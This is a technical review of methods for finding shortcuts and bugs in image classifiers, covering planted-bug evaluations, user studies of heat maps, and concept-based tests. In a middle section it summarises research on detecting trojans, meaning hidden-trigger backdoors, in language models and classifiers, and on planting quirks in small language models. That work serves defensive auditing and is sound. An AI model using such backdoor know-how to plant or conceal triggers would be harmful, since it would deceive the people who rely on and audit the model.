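A model can rely on an odd cue without performing worse. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) studies hard-to-see shortcuts in an image's spatial frequencies (how finely or coarsely its brightness varies). Models that use these shortcuts can perform well even on unfamiliar kinds of images, as long as the shortcuts do not stop them from learning other features.

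Whether a shortcut does harm also depends on where people use the model. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a classifier that labelled several harmless moles as melanomas when there were pen marks on the skin beside them. The share of harmless moles it recognised as harmless (its specificity) dropped significantly. The study also kept images with pen marks in its own dataset, but the researchers thought the marks were probably less of a problem there. Their classifier only had to tell invasive melanomas from early ones, so there were no harmless moles for it to mistake for melanomas.

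A practitioner can compute the error rates, but an expert may have to say which patients matter and label them. The count must also include the cases the model gets right. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. An auditor who collected only the other 10% might conclude that the model fails on every photograph of zebras with people.

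The chest drain clearly meets all three conditions in the classifier that Kina and Petersen trained on skewed data. The case is weaker for the MedCLIP classifiers, which did almost as well without drains.

### Planted bugs and clean controls

These checks can show whether one report is true. To learn how much to trust an auditor (any person or program that looks for bugs), researchers need many models that they already know to have or lack a bug. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an early version of the usual design. Researchers control which objects appear together in the training images, verify which models learned the correlation, and score data scientists on whether they can identify those models.

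Adebayo and colleagues worked out the design in more detail. In one of their tasks, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to classify X-rays by age group. Since a network might not learn to use the tag, they also measured its reliance with a "spurious score". They took untagged X-rays that the model had placed in another class, added the tag, and calculated the fraction that the model then classified as "pre-puberty". They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. Models with scores in between fit neither group, so the experiment provides little evidence about moderate reliance.

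The normal models are needed as controls because an auditor who condemned every model would catch every planted bug. Two rates describe an auditor's performance:

- The **hit rate** is the share of models with a bug in which the auditor finds it.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of models without a bug in which the auditor reports one.

Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps tend to highlight the tag even in normal models. They could not have learned this from the spurious models alone.

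Nobody can list all the faults of an ordinary model, so it is a poor test of whether reported bugs are real. Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem with SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of shapes. It deliberately mislabels certain combinations in the training data, such as every picture with both a square and a circle. They then check that the trained model is almost always wrong on these pictures and about 99% accurate on the others. Any other weakness that an auditor reports is a false discovery.

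Auditors must not know which models have the bug. It also matters whether they know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided 200 participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. A physician who examines an unfamiliar model usually has no such warning. Scoring should also be strict, so an auditor who says that a model "seems unreliable" should not be credited with finding the tag.

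### How often a report is true

Someone who receives a report wants to know how likely it is to be true. That depends on the hit rate h, the false-alarm rate a, and the base rate b, which is the share of all models that have a bug:

share of reports that are true = hb / (hb + a(1 − b))

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, of which 20% have a bug, and catches 80% of the bugs.

| | False-alarm rate of 30% | False-alarm rate of 5% |
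|---|---|---|
| True reports, from 200 models with a bug | 160 | 160 |
| False reports, from 800 models without one | 240 | 40 |
| All reports | 400 | 200 |
| Share that are true | 40% | 80% |

The two auditors find the same bugs, but most of the first auditor's reports are wrong. Finding more bugs would hardly help. Even with a perfect hit rate, a 30% false-alarm rate would mean that only 45% of the reports were true (200 of 440). A study that reports only hits therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which is the more important number.

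An auditor's reports can also look more reliable in an experiment than they would in practice if more of the experiment's models have bugs. If half the models have a planted bug, 73% of the first auditor's reports will be true, compared with 40% if a fifth of the models have a bug. (The 20% base rate is an assumption, as nobody knows the rate among classifiers in use.) Checking many cues in one model also makes a false alarm more likely. If an expert reads 100 SAE features and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

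### Whether planted bugs resemble natural ones

Hit rates on planted bugs are useful only if natural bugs are about as easy to find. SpotCheck's planted bugs come from wrong labels, but a natural bug, such as a model relying on drains, can arise even if every label is right.

Another difference is strength. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which teams built automatic detectors for "trojans", faults that a hidden trigger activates. The evaluators also tested the detectors on language models with weak trojans, whose triggers worked less reliably. In a question-answering task, the detectors' AUC typically fell by less than 0.05 on these models. In a later task with larger models, four detectors had perfect scores on the strong trojans, but the worst of the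 four did little better than guessing on the weak ones. This later comparison used only 12 weakly trojaned models.

The programme also showed that a "clean" model may not be free of bugs. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models set off false alarms in at least half of the teams' detectors. Reese and colleagues suspected that some of these models had learned exploitable shortcuts on their own, in which case the "false alarms" were partly real discoveries. They tested this by searching for small image patches that would work like triggers. The patches were less reliable than planted triggers, so Reese and colleagues concluded that natural faults did not seem to be distorting the scores. But they ran this test on round 11, where only one of the 108 clean models had set off that many false alarms, so it is weak evidence about the rounds with more suspicious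 models.

How researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to detect inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to read from some models' internals than from others'.

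One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It pointed to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% in models that had acquired a quirk by imitating one of these models. Quirks that the researchers put into the original training data were also usually among the hardest to read. The researchers left sparse autoencoders out of the main comparison because the autoencoders gave little valid signal.

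These figures do not carry over to classifiers. The models had about a billion parameters and produced text, and language models did the auditing. The strongest results also came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, and an outside auditor of a classifier may not have one. Researchers often plant a classifier's bug by contaminating its main training data, as with the hospital tag, so the bug may be harder to find than a quirk added after that training.

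A hit rate for one kind of planted bug is weak evidence about other kinds. Reese and colleagues report that trojans were much easier to detect when the evaluators had fine-tuned all the models from one source model, because detectors could look for odd changes in the weights. Detectors that reconstruct the trigger worked better on models trained from scratch. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found a similar problem with tests of methods for repairing models, where the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to rely on the benchmark most like their own problem.

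### Falsifying an explanation

A hospital's own classifier has no list of planted bugs to check against, so the only option is to test each claim about it. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for this in *From Explainable to Explained AI*. They treat a heat map as a measurement and reserve the word "explanation" for a plain-language hypothesis that predicts the model's output. A good explanation is open to criticism, hard to vary without losing its predictive power, and independent of its author's authority.

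They tried the procedure on a model that estimates colorectal cancer risk from microscope slides. They used earlier analyses to write an explanation of the model's score, which included the claims that disorganised tumour and tumour invading fat raise it, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then looked for counterexamples in a slide viewer connected to the model. The user finds a border between two kinds of tissue, moves a small window across it, and checks whether the score changes as the explanation predicts.

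Fat mixed with tumour cells consistently raised the score, as expected, but so did healthy glands, which should have lowered it. Immune cells raised it in the example shown, though other areas with immune cells often scored low. A window that shifts to take in glands on one side loses other tissue on the opposite side, so the test does not isolate the effect of the glands.

The glands also show why a model's reliance on a feature is not enough to tell whether there is a bug. A pathologist can say that healthy glands are no sign of danger, but it is less certain that they cause errors, because the model usually gives patches with these glands little weight when it scores the whole slide. Schirris and colleagues think they may be a problem on slides with little tumour.

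The second half of the procedure scores each explanation. The language model GPT-4o describes a patch of tissue, then uses the description and the explanation to predict whether the risk model scored the patch high or low. The explanation's score is the AUC, which measures how well these predictions match the risk model's actual scores.

| Explanation | AUC on all 132 patches | AUC on the 29 most extreme patches |
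|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsensical explanation scored close to chance and the reversed one well below it, so the method can reject a bad explanation. But it could not distinguish the detailed explanation from a one-line version. This may be partly because GPT-4o, now an old model, reads pathology images imperfectly, and because sorting patches into only "high" and "low" hides finer differences. For now, the sliding window is the more informative of the two tests because it identified specific claims that were wrong.

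## Do people find more bugs when they are shown explanations?

In experiments, explanations help people find bugs only modestly. People who see explanations sometimes become more wary of a faulty model, but they seldom reject it outright. To know whether the explanation made the difference, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the model's predictions. They also need to include sound models, to check whether people are detecting bugs or just becoming more suspicious of models in general.

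Four user studies from 2020 to 2022 provide most of the evidence, and only one had both a comparison group and a model without bugs. The studies recruited practitioners, people with some background in machine learning, and lay people, but no domain experts.

### When the predictions give the fault away

For their 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and a heat map for each photograph. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell, and gave a reason.

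There were five situations:

- a sound model that recognised ten breeds
- a model whose last layer had gone back to random weights
- a model trained on random labels
- a model trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees
- the sound model applied to breeds it had never learned

Participants firmly rejected the model with the reset layer and the one trained on random labels, and they did not recommend the model tested on breeds outside its training data. In all three cases they mostly gave the wrong predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the heat maps. This is sensible, since people who can recognise a dog's breed can see that a prediction is wrong without a heat map.

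Adebayo and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the task, since people might use the maps more in a field they know nothing about. But a domain expert is much like someone looking at familiar dogs. A radiologist can check many of a classifier's answers by looking at the film, and might also ignore the maps when the answers are visibly wrong. Explanations would be more useful for finding a shortcut, because a classifier that relies on one can still give answers that look right.

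### When the predictions look right

The model trained on backgrounds is the relevant case. Participants saw its predictions for dogs on the same backgrounds it had trained on, so the predictions were presumably mostly correct. The average ratings depended heavily on the type of heat map. (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.)

| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
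|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the sound model when shown the first two kinds of map, but rated the faulty model slightly higher when shown integrated gradients. For all three kinds of map, most participants said that the faulty model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended selling the model.

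The usual summary of this experiment, that people relied on predictions and ignored the maps, is therefore too strong for the one bug that people couldn't see from the predictions. But we can't tell from the experiment how much the maps helped, because every participant saw them. The photographs alone may also have made participants suspicious, since the researchers had pasted the dogs onto the backgrounds.

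In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the missing comparison group. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field at all. They again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Some saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Only one of the two random groups had a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

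| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning or an explanation, people gave both models a median rating of 4, so the predictions alone did not reveal the shortcut. Showing people SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations lowered the median to 3 for the model with the shortcut and left it at 4 for the model without it. Showing them influential training images lowered both medians to 3, which looks more like general suspicion than detection of the shortcut. People who got a warning but no explanation rated the model with the shortcut higher than the one without it, so the warning alone did not help.

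Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores gave the shortcut model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user does not know about the shortcut, which is right if success means rejecting the model. But the explanations did have an effect, because the drop from 4 to 3 was statistically significant for all three methods.

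Even so, lowering a rating by one point is far from finding a bug. Someone who answers 3 may have noticed the shortcut or merely found the explanation odd. The rating does not distinguish these cases, and a developer cannot fix a model from a vague doubt alone.

### Whether the explanation contains the answer

People may miss a shortcut because they overlook the evidence in an explanation, or because the explanation contains none. Both Adebayo papers also compared explanations by computer to distinguish these possibilities. They compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

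Some bugs left almost no visible trace in the heat maps. In the 2020 work, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same training images of birds and dogs from two networks, one that had learned an image with its correct label and one that had learned it with the wrong label. The two maps for an image had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. Several methods also produced nearly the same map after the researchers reset the upper layers of a network. Even a trained person could not find these faults from those maps.

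In their 2022 work, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They scored each heat map by how closely it matched an ideal one that highlighted only the shortcut. For hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it relied on the blur. An auditor who already suspected the blur would therefore have seen little to confirm it.

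The tag had the opposite problem: models appeared to rely on it in the maps even when they did not. On hand X-rays with a tag, sound models' maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map. On the dog photographs, maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. Because these ranges overlap, someone who saw a bright tag on one of the dog maps would have learned very little about the model.

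TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It identified the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, though it had trouble with the blur. But it did not reveal shortcuts that nobody had tested for. The scores for ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ detectably between sound and faulty models, so a radiologist who tested every structure that matters for judging the age of a hand would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

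An automated method for proposing concepts, which cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidates, did not solve this. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Rankings of training images could even make a model with a shortcut look better. One common check is the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share went up in models with a shortcut. Users could expose the tag only by starting from an image that contained it and noticing that the top-ranked images did too.

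### A reply from *Explainer Divergence Scores*

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed part of this conclusion. They asked whether explanations contain any information about an unknown shortcut, regardless of whether a person could see it. Their method puts a second classifier in the person's place:

1. For one kind of shortcut, train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not.
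2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind, and label each explanation according to whether its model used the shortcut.
3. Train the second classifier to predict that label from a single explanation.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% means that it did no better than guessing.

The researchers used two sets of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional shapes. The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

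| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All of these are better than guessing. For the three-dimensional shapes, the heat maps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even when the image did not contain it and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that a person could use. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about shortcuts, often in a form that people cannot perceive.

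They also had a fair criticism of the similarity measures. They made artificial heat maps, some perfect and some pure noise, for a model with a known shortcut. On the measure that Adebayo and colleagues used for known shortcuts, the perfect maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97. The second classifier's accuracy was 82% with the perfect maps and 51% with the noise. Interpreting a high similarity score therefore requires a baseline.

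The reply is less convincing on the main question. The second classifier was trained on explanations of 140 models, labeled by whether each model used the shortcut, so the shortcut was not really unknown. A hospital that wants to check one pneumothorax classifier has no such collection of labeled models. To build one, it would have to choose a shortcut to plant, and if it already suspected that shortcut, it could test for it directly.

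Another possible reason for the high scores is that the two groups of models had trained on different images. The second classifier may have recognised side effects of that training that would differ in another dataset. Cardozo and colleagues have no clear hypothesis for why extracted concepts were informative on unrelated images.

Their result also doesn't contradict the experiment with 200 people, because they tested no human participants. If they are right, a program might get more useful information from an explanation than a person does. That supports building automated detectors, but it gives little reason to show heat maps to physicians.

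### People who set out to look for bugs

*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 18 machine-learning practitioners each spent an hour with a classifier that recognised ten bird species. The researchers had planted several bugs by choosing the training images. For example, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The pine grosbeaks were all red males, so the model tended to mistake the yellow females for goldfinches.

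The practitioners could go from a table of the model's errors to the images behind each error, shown with SmoothGrad maps. The tool also listed, in words, the features associated with each predicted species, such as "cactus" or "green body". Crowdworkers had supplied these words by describing the highlighted parts of the images. The practitioners could search for any feature, and a reference page explained which features an ornithologist would consider relevant.

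Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. The average was 3.5, and the best participants found up to seven. Participants earned a full point for identifying a bug and suggesting a sensible correction, and half a point for describing the bug well without one. These scores are much stronger evidence that participants detected bugs than a low rating would be, because participants had to say what was wrong.

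Balayn and colleagues found large differences between participants. Some people with little experience of image models did not know where to start, and found one bug or none. Three very experienced people also found fewer than two, because they did not want to look for bugs by examining the model's features. The researchers left these three out of their plots.

Much of the difference from the Adebayo experiments probably comes from the task. Adebayo's participants judged whether a model was good enough. Balayn's participants were taking over an intern's model and were asked which issues needed improvement and how. They could also test their suspicions. If they thought the model was using the cactus, they could search for other images with a cactus and check the predictions. Participants in the 2020 study had to judge each model from the few examples that the researchers had chosen.

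The researchers also gave participants help that a physician alone with a new classifier would not have. After a period of free exploration, they discussed four specific failures with each participant. Participants did not think to look for bugs behind correct predictions until the researchers nudged them, although some found such bugs by accident. A test score does not reveal these bugs. When participants were stuck, describing how others had used the explanations was enough to help them.

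Most importantly, the experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how many of the 3.5 bugs the practitioners would have found with only the table of errors and the images. The grosbeak bug is visible from the errors alone, since the misclassified birds are yellow and the training birds are red. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem in a similar way, by reading through a network's mistakes. The experiment also didn't include a model without bugs, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

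Some participants raised false alarms. Some formed a hypothesis from a handful of images and never checked it. Others assumed that whatever a map highlighted on a correctly classified bird must be a good feature, so different highlights on a misclassified bird must be the problem. One decided early that the model was biased towards colour in general, then looked only for evidence that supported this.

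None of the participants knew much about birds, so they used the reference page in place of an expert to decide what the model should look at. They said the lists of features would be easier to use in a field they knew. This suggests that domain experts could do well with such a tool, but the study did not test any experts. One participant who worked with medical images wanted to search directly for background objects, such as parts of a pacemaker, that models were already known to learn. The search is easier for someone who has an idea of what to look for, as with the warning in the 2022 experiment.

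### Misreading the explanation

Practitioners did worse in an earlier study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they worked with census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers asked a question about each of six issues and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying that more tests were needed.

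| Issue | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of job appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 might not suit a present-day model | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

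Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 issues each, but this overstates how much the tools helped. A data scientist could recognise the last two issues through general good sense, without any explanation. For the four faults in the data itself, participants made 11 of 44 possible discoveries, an average of one each, even though the questions directed them to the right columns.

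The false ages caused an obvious spike at 38 in the chart relating age to income. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Poor explanations cannot account for all of this. Five of the 11 used SHAP on a more complex model, but the other six used a generalised additive model, which predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each feature. A chart of one feature's contribution therefore shows the model's actual calculation. The spike accurately showed what the model had learned, but people explained it away.

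Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning. Half saw the real explanations, and half saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The scrambled versions made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did pay some attention to the content. But their confidence in the explanations and their willingness to deploy the model were about the same. Overall, only about a third of the participants were neutral or negative about deployment.

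Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score in an explanation of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the charts of the whole model. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. This is some evidence that training helps, but neither the observation study nor the survey had a group without explanations.

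*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a debugging exercise with 234 people. The exercise was meant to teach them when to trust a model by showing them its strengths and weaknesses. It did not improve their estimates of the model's performance or make their reliance on it more appropriate. The study aimed to improve everyday use of a model, so it is weak evidence about whether such an exercise would help people find a planted bug.

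### Heat maps compared with the model's confidence

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied a narrower use of heat maps: warning that a particular prediction is wrong. They compared the maps with the confidence score that every classifier already provides. If a map adds nothing to that score, it is hard to justify as a warning of individual errors.

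They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design, on ChestX-ray14, the collection in which the radiologist noticed the drain problem. They then examined 303,768 decisions by each network about whether a film showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. The films came from the original hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. When the networks reported a finding, they were wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, so there were many errors to detect.

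To judge the maps without human readers, the researchers calculated how strongly each one concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the heat map's total that lies in the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, E is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the highlighting is spread evenly, E is 1. A low value means the network used the edges of the film, which may contain text or markers but no disease.

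They measured how often a correct reported finding had a higher E than a wrong one, with 0.5 again meaning chance. The result was between 0.48 and 0.54 in five of the six combinations of network and site, and 0.62 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The same measure for confidence, defined as the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold, was between 0.61 and 0.69 in all six.

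The main test was whether adding E improved an error detector that already used confidence. The researchers fitted the detector at the original hospital and applied it to all three sites. Adding E changed its performance by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011. The largest loss was in Hanoi, where maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with fewer errors. At the original hospital they had been associated with slightly more, so the detector adjusted in the wrong direction. Refitting it with local labels did not make the maps useful for reported findings, though it gave small gains for missed findings at some sites.

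There is a partly mathematical reason for this. In the convolutional network, the Grad-CAM map (before it discards negative values) adds up to a multiple of the class score minus a constant:

sum of the map = HW(z − b)

Here H and W are the map's height and width in cells, z is the class score, and b is the constant. The total amount of highlighting therefore adds no information beyond the score, and only its location could. But the location was usually plausible for wrong findings too, since a map can highlight the chest even when the network has mistaken a harmless shadow for a tumour.

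In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest E reduced it to 50.3%. The network had a more serious fault at Stanford, where it caught fewer than 1% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the original hospital. It still ranked films with oedema well above most others, so the main problem was the decision threshold. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a sample of local films.

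This is strong evidence against treating a plausible heat map as a sign that a prediction is correct. It is weaker evidence about finding shortcuts, because E measures only whether the highlighting is on the chest. A chest drain lies mostly within that region, so a map that highlighted only the drain could get an excellent score. A radiologist shown that map might recognise the drain immediately, but Chapagai and colleagues did not show the maps to any readers.

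## How does changing a concept test a hypothesis, and does it help people?

A tester can check whether a classifier relies on chest drains by removing the drain from the picture or the concept of a drain from inside the model. A program can also search for the change that would correct a classifier's mistake. In the few experiments with people, participants readily adopted these tests and began to judge explanations by how the model responded. There is little evidence so far that the tests help people find faults they would otherwise have missed, or make better decisions with a model's help.

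### Correcting a value in a concept bottleneck model

The test is simplest in a concept bottleneck model, which is designed to predict from concepts alone. One part of the network, g, converts the input x into a short list of concept values, and another part, f, computes the prediction f(g(x)) from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such a model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Radiologists had already recorded these concepts for the training X-rays, so the researchers could train each value to match its concept.

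To intervene, a user replaces one concept's value and reruns f. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact can correct the value and see whether the grade changes. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, explains how this also helps to locate a fault. Suppose a model labels a living room as a bedroom. If it detected a bed that isn't there, and setting "bed" to zero corrects the label, the fault lies in detecting the concept. If all the concept values were already right, the fault lies in how the model combines them.

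Koh and colleagues tested the idea without human users, using a program to replace the model's values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But correction slightly increased the error of one version, which they had trained mainly to get the grade right and only loosely to match the concepts. In that version, the number labelled "bone spur" no longer corresponded exactly to what a radiologist means by the term. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that an informed choice of which concepts to correct could reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, for the same number of corrections.

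The same problem with concept values appeared in an astronomy paper, *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026). Yin sorted stars that vary in brightness into six classes, using twelve concepts such as the period of the variation. One version of the model learned to estimate the concepts from each star's brightness over time. Adding random noise to these estimates cut the accuracy from 92.9% to 52.7%, and then replacing them with the true values raised it only to 68.5%. The model did much worse with the true values than with its own original estimates because f had learned to work with those estimates. The paper's abstract describes the correction as recovering 73.7% of the lost accuracy, but 73.7% is the final accuracy as a share of the original (68.5/92.9). The model regained 15.8 of the 40.2 points it had lost, or 39%.

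Yin also reports that changing one or two concept values would correct 58 of 157 misclassified stars in a version that took those values directly from a star catalogue. This isn't evidence of what an astronomer could do, because no astronomers took part and the procedure relied on knowing each star's true class. It looked for values that were unusual for that class and changed them to the class average.

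Bottleneck models are of limited use for finding an unknown shortcut, because a user can switch off the drain concept only if someone put "drain" on the list. Even if "drain" is not on the list, the model may still use drains, because the value for another concept may respond to them. Knab and colleagues describe this leakage, which can occur when the listed concepts do not capture everything the task requires. Checking concept accuracy may not reveal it. Koh and colleagues note that a model with a spurious correlation can score well on validation data that are skewed in the same way. Most classifiers also have no bottleneck, so a hospital that has bought an ordinary one needs a different test.

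### Turning a feature up or down

Activation steering means changing a network's internal activations while it computes a prediction. A sparse autoencoder makes this possible for single concepts in an ordinary network, because it rewrites the activations as a sum of features. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) let the user rescale a feature's activation a by a chosen amount m:

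a′ = a(1 + m), with m from −1 to 1

The feature is off at m = −1, unchanged at 0, and twice as strong at 1. The program then recomputes the prediction. Suppressing a feature tests whether the prediction depends on the concept, and amplifying it tests whether more of the concept pushes the prediction further.

Suppose a pneumothorax classifier uses only two features, the drain and the pleural line (a thin white line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung), and computes

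logit = 1.2 × drain + 0.9 × pleural line − 2.0

The probability of pneumothorax is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), and the model reports the disease if this is above 0.5. Here are three invented films:

| Film | Drain | Pleural line | Probability | Drain suppressed | Drain doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.998 |

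Film A supports the hypothesis. Its logit is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 with the drain and −2.0 without it, so the model reports a pneumothorax only because of the drain. In film C the drain adds just as much to the logit, but the pleural line is so strong that the model still reports a pneumothorax without the drain. A tester who tried only film C and looked only at the final answer would wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on drains.

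In Film B, the dangerous case, the patient has a collapsed lung but no drain, and the model misses the collapse. The slider multiplies the drain activation, which is zero here, so moving it has no effect. The tester therefore can't use it to find out whether the model would have caught the collapse if there had been a drain. Testing this requires a rule that adds to the activation instead of multiplying it. Adding 2 gives a probability of 0.90, so the model would have caught the collapse. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an additive change of this kind.

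Labarta and colleagues rank features by activation times gradient. For a linear score like this one, that product (here 2 × 1.2 = 2.4) already equals the effect of suppressing the feature, so the user learns something new from the test mainly at earlier layers.

### Searching for the change that would correct a mistake

With a slider, the user has to choose which concept to change. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) automates this choice. Given a misclassified input, the method looks for a small change in concepts that would lead the model to the right answer.

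1. Build a library of concepts. Abid and colleagues used 170 for everyday photographs, including objects, settings, textures and qualities such as blurriness.
2. Learn a concept activation vector for each one, usually from 100 images that show the concept and 100 that do not. Drop any concept that the vector cannot reliably detect in new images, which left 168.
3. Find the weights w that minimise

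L(y, t(b(x) + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂

Here b is the lower part of the network, t is the upper part, y is the correct class, and each cᵢ is a concept vector scaled so that one unit is the largest amount seen in the data. The loss L is small when the altered activations make the network predict the correct class. The two penalties keep the changes small and limit their number.

4. Report the weights as scores. A large positive score means that adding the concept would help to correct the mistake, and a large negative score means that removing it would.

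The search also can't add a concept that is already in the image, remove one that is absent, or exceed the largest amount seen in the data. In film B, the pleural line is already there, so the method can't add more of it, but it can add a drain. A high score for "drain" would mean that the model would have detected the collapse if the patient had had one, which the radiologist could not learn from the multiplying slider.

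To check the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 animal classifiers with planted shortcuts. In one, every training photograph of a dog also had snow in it. For each classifier, they took misclassified photographs of the affected animal without the cue and checked whether the method ranked the missing cue among its top three concepts. It did in 95% of cases on average, compared with 4% for control models without the planted shortcut. The difference is good evidence that the scores reflect what a model learned and not just what is absent from the picture.

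In this test, the concept library included the planted cue, and someone had already identified the model's mistakes. An auditor may not have these advantages. When the researchers removed the cue from the library, the method could only identify it indirectly, through similar concepts or ones that tend to occur with it. Because the method starts from errors, it also can't explain cases where a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

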